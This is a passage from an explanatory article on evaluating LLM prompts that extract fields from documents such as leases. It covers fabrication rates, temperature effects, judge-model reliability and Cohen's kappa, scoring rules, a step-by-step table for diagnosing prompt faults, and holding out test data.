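Software can make a larger difference. At 32,000 tokens, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 14.4 percent of the time on one platform but 6.4 to 8.4 percent on another. Roig suspects the cause was different versions of the program that ran the model, so a test log should record the version along with the model's name and settings.

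Roig also argues that a temperature above 0 often reduces fabrication, but the results, if anything, favour 0. The study compared 0 with three higher temperatures across 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. One of the higher settings gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53 percent of the combinations, but if temperature had no effect, that figure would be about 75 percent. The differences were usually small. The practical course is to test at the temperature the finished system will use and to run the whole set at least three times.

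It also helps to record results separately for each field. The average error rate is the same whether two fields are each wrong in half of the runs or one is wrong in every run and the other in none. But a field that is wrong in every run probably has a poor definition or a misleading passage, which someone can fix.

### Errors in the marking

A program can score blank fields because it only has to check whether each field holds a value. A person or another model usually has to judge free text, and either can make mistakes.

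Usman had a second model check the judge that marked the prose answers, and the two agreed 93 percent of the time. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because most of the answers were fabrications, so two judges who mostly answered "fabricated" would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Here it was 0.61, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 82 percent agreement.

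A judge's mistakes matter most when the model's errors are rare. Suppose a model fabricates answers for 10 of 1,000 blank fields, and a judge classifies both fabrications and correct abstentions with 95 percent accuracy. The judge will flag nine or ten of the fabrications and about 50 correct abstentions, for an apparent fabrication rate of 6 percent instead of 1 percent. To measure the judge's mistakes, a tester can give it answers already known to be correct or fabricated, half of each, and count how many correct answers it flags and how many fabrications it misses.

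Fixed rules cause errors too. LlamaIndex's scoring uses no judge, but it treats the text "1,000" and the number 1000 as different values. Contextual AI's scoring allows a tolerance for amounts and uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare free text. This lets it accept differences in format, but it may also accept real differences. For leases, exact matching works for dates and rents once a program has put them in a standard format, and a person can read the rest.

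Human checking is feasible on a small scale. Megahed and colleagues had four reviewers compare the output of two inexpensive models with 30 vehicle recall notices. The reviewers marked the fields fully correct in 98.6 percent of 720 ratings. With only 30 notices, the result may not hold for recall notices in general.

### Finding the cause of an error

When a test turns up an error, changing one part of the prompt at a time can locate the fault. The first step is to run the unchanged prompt five times to see how often the error occurs. If it occurs in only half of runs, a single run of a changed prompt has a 50 percent chance of avoiding the error even if the change had no effect, but five runs in a row would all avoid it by chance only about 3 percent of the time.

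| Change to the prompt | If the result changes | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep only the needed passage, with the same question and form | The error goes away: the fault is in the other text or in the search that supplied it | The error remains: suspect the question, the definition, the form or the model, and go straight to the last row |
| Add neutral filler until the prompt is as long as before | The error returns: the model has trouble with the length | Length alone is not the cause |
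| Replace the filler with distractors from the original file, keeping the length and the passage's position | The error returns: other text competes with the answer | Restore the original order and headings, which may be at fault |
| Ask for prose, or for a form with an escape value | The error goes away: the form forces or encourages it | Rewrite the definition, then try another model |

If the error depends on the prompt's length, the prompt should be shortened or the documents given one at a time. If the error returns when distractors are added, the file should be cleaned as described earlier, starting with any document that gives a different value for the same item.

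When the model invents a break date, no passage contains the answer, so the tester can start instead with the whole lease and nothing else. If the model still invents a date, the likely causes are a question that assumes a break clause exists and a form that requires a date. If it invents one only when other leases are present, the date may come from one of them, which the tester can check by searching them for it.

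Switching to prose does not help every model. In Usman's social media test, it almost eliminated fabrication by GPT-5.5, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fabricated at least as often as before.

A prompt may have more than one fault, so fixing one may improve the result without fully correcting it. None of these studies tests the whole sequence, so it is worth confirming a diagnosis by making only the suspected repair to the original prompt. That run should include the fields that were already right, because an instruction that stops System B from filling blanks may also make it miss 50 rents.

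A prompt adjusted until it passes on 20 leases will perform better on those 20 than on others, so the final measurement needs leases that weren't used to adjust it. RIKER can generate a new set by changing the random seed, and in Roig's first study the best models' accuracy varied by less than 2 percent across four such sets. A tester using real leases has to set some aside at the start.
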